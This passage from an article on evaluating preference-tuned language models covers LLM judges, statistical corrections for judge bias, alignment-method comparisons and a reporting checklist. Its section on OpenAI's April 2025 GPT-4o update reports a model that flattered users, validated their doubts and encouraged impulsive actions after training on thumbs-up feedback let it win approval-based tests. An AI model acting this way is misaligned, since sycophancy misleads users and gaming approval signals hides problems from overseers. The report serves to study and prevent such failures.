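The covariance is the share of items that both award to the summariser minus the product of the two win rates, or 0.42 − 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.096. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and 1 + n/N is 1.06, so w is 0.096 / (0.24 × 1.06), or about 0.38.

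| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.0% | 0.7 |
| People alone | 54.0% | 2.9 |
| Full correction (w = 1) | 56.0% | 3.2 |
| Weighted correction (w = 0.38) | 54.8% | 2.7 |

The judge's result has by far the smallest standard error, but that error doesn't account for the judge's bias. Its 95% interval runs from 60.7% to 63.3%, which would convince most readers that the summariser is better than its opponent. The interval for the weighted estimate runs from 49.5% to 60.0%, so the data don't yet show that people prefer the summariser.

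*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method stays valid even when the predictions are poor, because it never treats them as the truth. But the human-rated items must be a random sample of the same pool. If people rate only the cases that were difficult for the judge, the correction will be wrong for the others.

### How many human ratings a judge saves

In this example, 5,300 verdicts from the judge added as much precision as about 50 more human ratings would have. The weighted estimate is as precise as an estimate from 351 human ratings alone. To narrow the 95% interval to ±3 points, the evaluator would need about 920 human ratings with the judge and 1,060 without it.

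More verdicts from the same judge would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for win-or-loss verdicts on randomly chosen items, no unbiased correction can make n human ratings worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example ρ is 0.39, so the limit is 355. The table shows the limit for 300 human ratings when both win rates are 50%.

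| Agreement | Correlation | 300 human ratings are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 313 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 357 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 469 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 833 |

A moderately accurate judge therefore saves few human ratings. Saving many requires a level of agreement with human raters that judges seldom reach on open-ended answers. When win rates are near 50%, the full correction is worse than using human ratings alone unless agreement is above about 75%.

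The limit of half on the saving, which Han and Kim cited from the same paper, applies only to judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. The invented judge's 70% agreement is above the summariser's 54% win rate, yet its saving is far from half. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, an instruction-following test, the best possible saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. Using the probability a judge gives to an answer, rather than its plain verdict, consistently helped on knowledge questions.

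A judge can also have high agreement with people but a low correlation with their ratings. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, had GPT-5.2 judge 5,360 Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved an early GPT-4 Turbo model. It agreed with the human voters on 72% of them, but the correlation was only 0.18. The GPT-4 Turbo model had won 76% of the comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would have had higher agreement than GPT-5.2 while providing no information. At a correlation of 0.18, adding the judge's ratings to 300 human ratings is at most as useful as having 310 human ratings.

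Xu and Sun found that the weighted correction improved results only marginally on this data. They did better by training a classifier to predict when the judge would agree with people, then using the judge's verdicts only on comparisons where the classifier predicted agreement. The classifier must be trained on human votes, so a team with 300 votes may not be able to train a good one.

These limits are consistent with Han and Kim's finding that a good judge needs only 25 verdicts to pick the voters' favourite from two clearly different models. Identifying the better model takes much less information than measuring the difference without bias. A judge is therefore most useful for discarding weak checkpoints early, so the team can use its human ratings on the few that remain.

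### Correcting a before-and-after comparison

A team might save money by estimating the judge's error on the old checkpoint and applying the same correction to the new one, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse the result.

Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which for comparisons is

J = share of the model's human-rated wins that the judge calls wins + share of its losses that the judge calls losses − 1

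A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. In the invented example, the judge recognises 126 of the 162 wins and 84 of the 138 losses, so J is 0.78 + 0.61 − 1, or 0.39.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses these shares to work backwards from the judge's win rate to the human one:

corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + share of losses recognised − 1) / J

This correction changes the judge's 62% to 59.2%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Dividing by J multiplies every error by 2.6, so the correction is a poor choice with such a weak judge. When comparing checkpoints, a team can reuse the two shares for another model without collecting new labels, but if the judge is better at assessing one model than the other, dividing by J magnifies that difference too.

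Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A second judge showed a similar gap. Applying one model's correction to the other on these questions produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In a simulation where the true difference was 5 points, a shared correction was worse than no correction once the gap in J reached 0.3.

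A judge may well make different errors on the checkpoints before and after preference tuning, so people should rate a sample from each. If each corrected win rate has a standard error of 2.7 points and the samples are independent, the measured gain has a standard error of 3.8 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that alone doesn't justify using the same correction for both models, because a small sample often fails to detect a real difference.

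### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Statistical corrections can't help if nobody measures the quality that has got worse. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

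OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

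Before release, the company had several kinds of evidence:

- Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model, suggested that they liked it.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

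The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the positive numbers. It released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

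The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained partly on those same ratings. A model that learns to win immediate approval will do well on a test of immediate approval, whether or not it serves users better. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

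OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to list known limitations when announcing updates. Its account includes no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how strong the positive results were.

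Letting any tester stop a release on a hunch would also block good releases, because many hunches are wrong. It is better to turn the hunch into a small test. If testers feel that a model is too agreeable, they can write 100 prompts in which a user asks for approval of a bad plan, and have people rate the old and new versions' replies without knowing which is which. If the old version endorses 10 of the plans and the new one 25, the difference is 15 points with a standard error of about 5. The test takes a few people a day or two, and it would have been enough to detect a change that large.

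### When no method wins on every measure

Even accurate measures may not produce a single ranking. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) tuned the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, and compared the results on five qualities. They trained on AlpacaFarm instructions and a set of safety preferences.

The table shows scores out of 100 on unfamiliar inputs, mainly the AlpacaEval instructions and 700 harmful prompts. For factuality and conciseness, the score is the share of answers that a judge rated at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity measures whether the model offers a helpful alternative when it refuses a harmful request. Variety measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

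| Method | Variety | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.6 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 60.2 |
| PPO | 53.6 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 52.2 | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 91.7 |
| KTO | 50.0 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 80.3 |
| ORPO | 55.9 | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 71.2 |

Each of the four preference methods comes first on at least one quality, although KTO's lead over DPO on factuality is small enough to be due to chance. DPO's answers are the safest and most proactive, but also the least concise.

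If the columns are averaged, the winner depends on the weights. With equal weights, PPO scores 60.2 and DPO 59.8, which is effectively a tie. Counting factuality twice puts DPO ahead by about 1 point, while counting conciseness twice puts PPO ahead by more than 5. A team that chooses the weights after seeing the scores can therefore get whichever result it prefers.

A minimum score for the most important quality is easier to defend than an average. If a public assistant must score at least 85 on safety, only PPO and DPO remain. The developers can then choose PPO if users want short answers, or DPO if they care more about factuality.

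The ranking also depends on the task. On Reddit TL;DR summaries, which none of the models had been tuned to write, the four preference methods scored almost the same. A separate classifier classed 80.5% to 81.2% of their summaries as faithful, compared with 75.8% for SFT. DPO and KTO scored 53.4 and 52.9 on conciseness, about the same as SFT's 52.9, although Janiak and colleagues write that both methods did exceptionally well. The generalisation gaps for DPO and KTO look good only because both scored so low on the familiar instructions.

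Someone who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen best-of-16 sampling, which scored highest at 88.3%, but only 12.0% of its summaries were at least as concise as the reference.

The safety scores deserve more trust than the conciseness scores because the judge agreed with people on 98.4% of safety verdicts but only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts. Random errors would shrink the gap between PPO and DPO on conciseness, so they can't explain why it is so large, but a consistent bias in the judge could. The human check also used answers from four larger models, including the judge itself, so agreement may differ for the models in the table. The SFT model had no safety training, so comparing it with the other methods on safety is partly a comparison of training data.

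### What to fix before the run and what to report

Before anyone sees a score, the team should write down how it will decide. For a summariser that has been through further training, the rule might be to accept the new checkpoint if it meets three conditions:

1. In direct comparisons with the old checkpoint, the 95% interval for its human win rate is entirely above 45%.
2. The share of supported sentences has fallen by no more than 2 points.
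3. The team has tested every specific objection from people who tried the model by hand.

If the two checkpoints are equally good, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of meeting the first condition. A team that can collect only 300 should accept a wider limit in advance or admit that it can't answer the question.

The judge's setup also needs fixing. Many judge prompts include a few worked examples with their verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the balance of positive and negative examples can raise a judge's scores but not lower them. The study covered one judge that accepted or rejected single answers, so the effect may differ when a judge compares answers. It recommends balancing the examples, repeating the evaluation with at least four different sets, adding a run with no examples, and checking the judge against human judgments on each kind of input.

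The report should then let a reader repeat the decision, or reach a different one. It should include:

- The human win rate, the judge's raw win rate and the corrected win rate for every checkpoint, with intervals, the number of items behind each, and the value of w.
- The correlation between judge and human verdicts for each checkpoint, because agreement alone can mislead.
- The judge's exact version and prompt, with the mean and spread of its scores if the prompt contained examples.
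- Every measure chosen in advance, including those that got worse, and the limit set for each.
- Median answer length, the share of ties, and at least one measure of variety.
- Results for each kind of input separately, with the scores of the model before preference tuning.
- The training settings, the number of runs, and how the team picked the checkpoint it tested.
- Any signal used both to train the model and to test it.
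- What people noticed when they used the model, and what the team did about it.
- The smallest loss that the test had a good chance of detecting.
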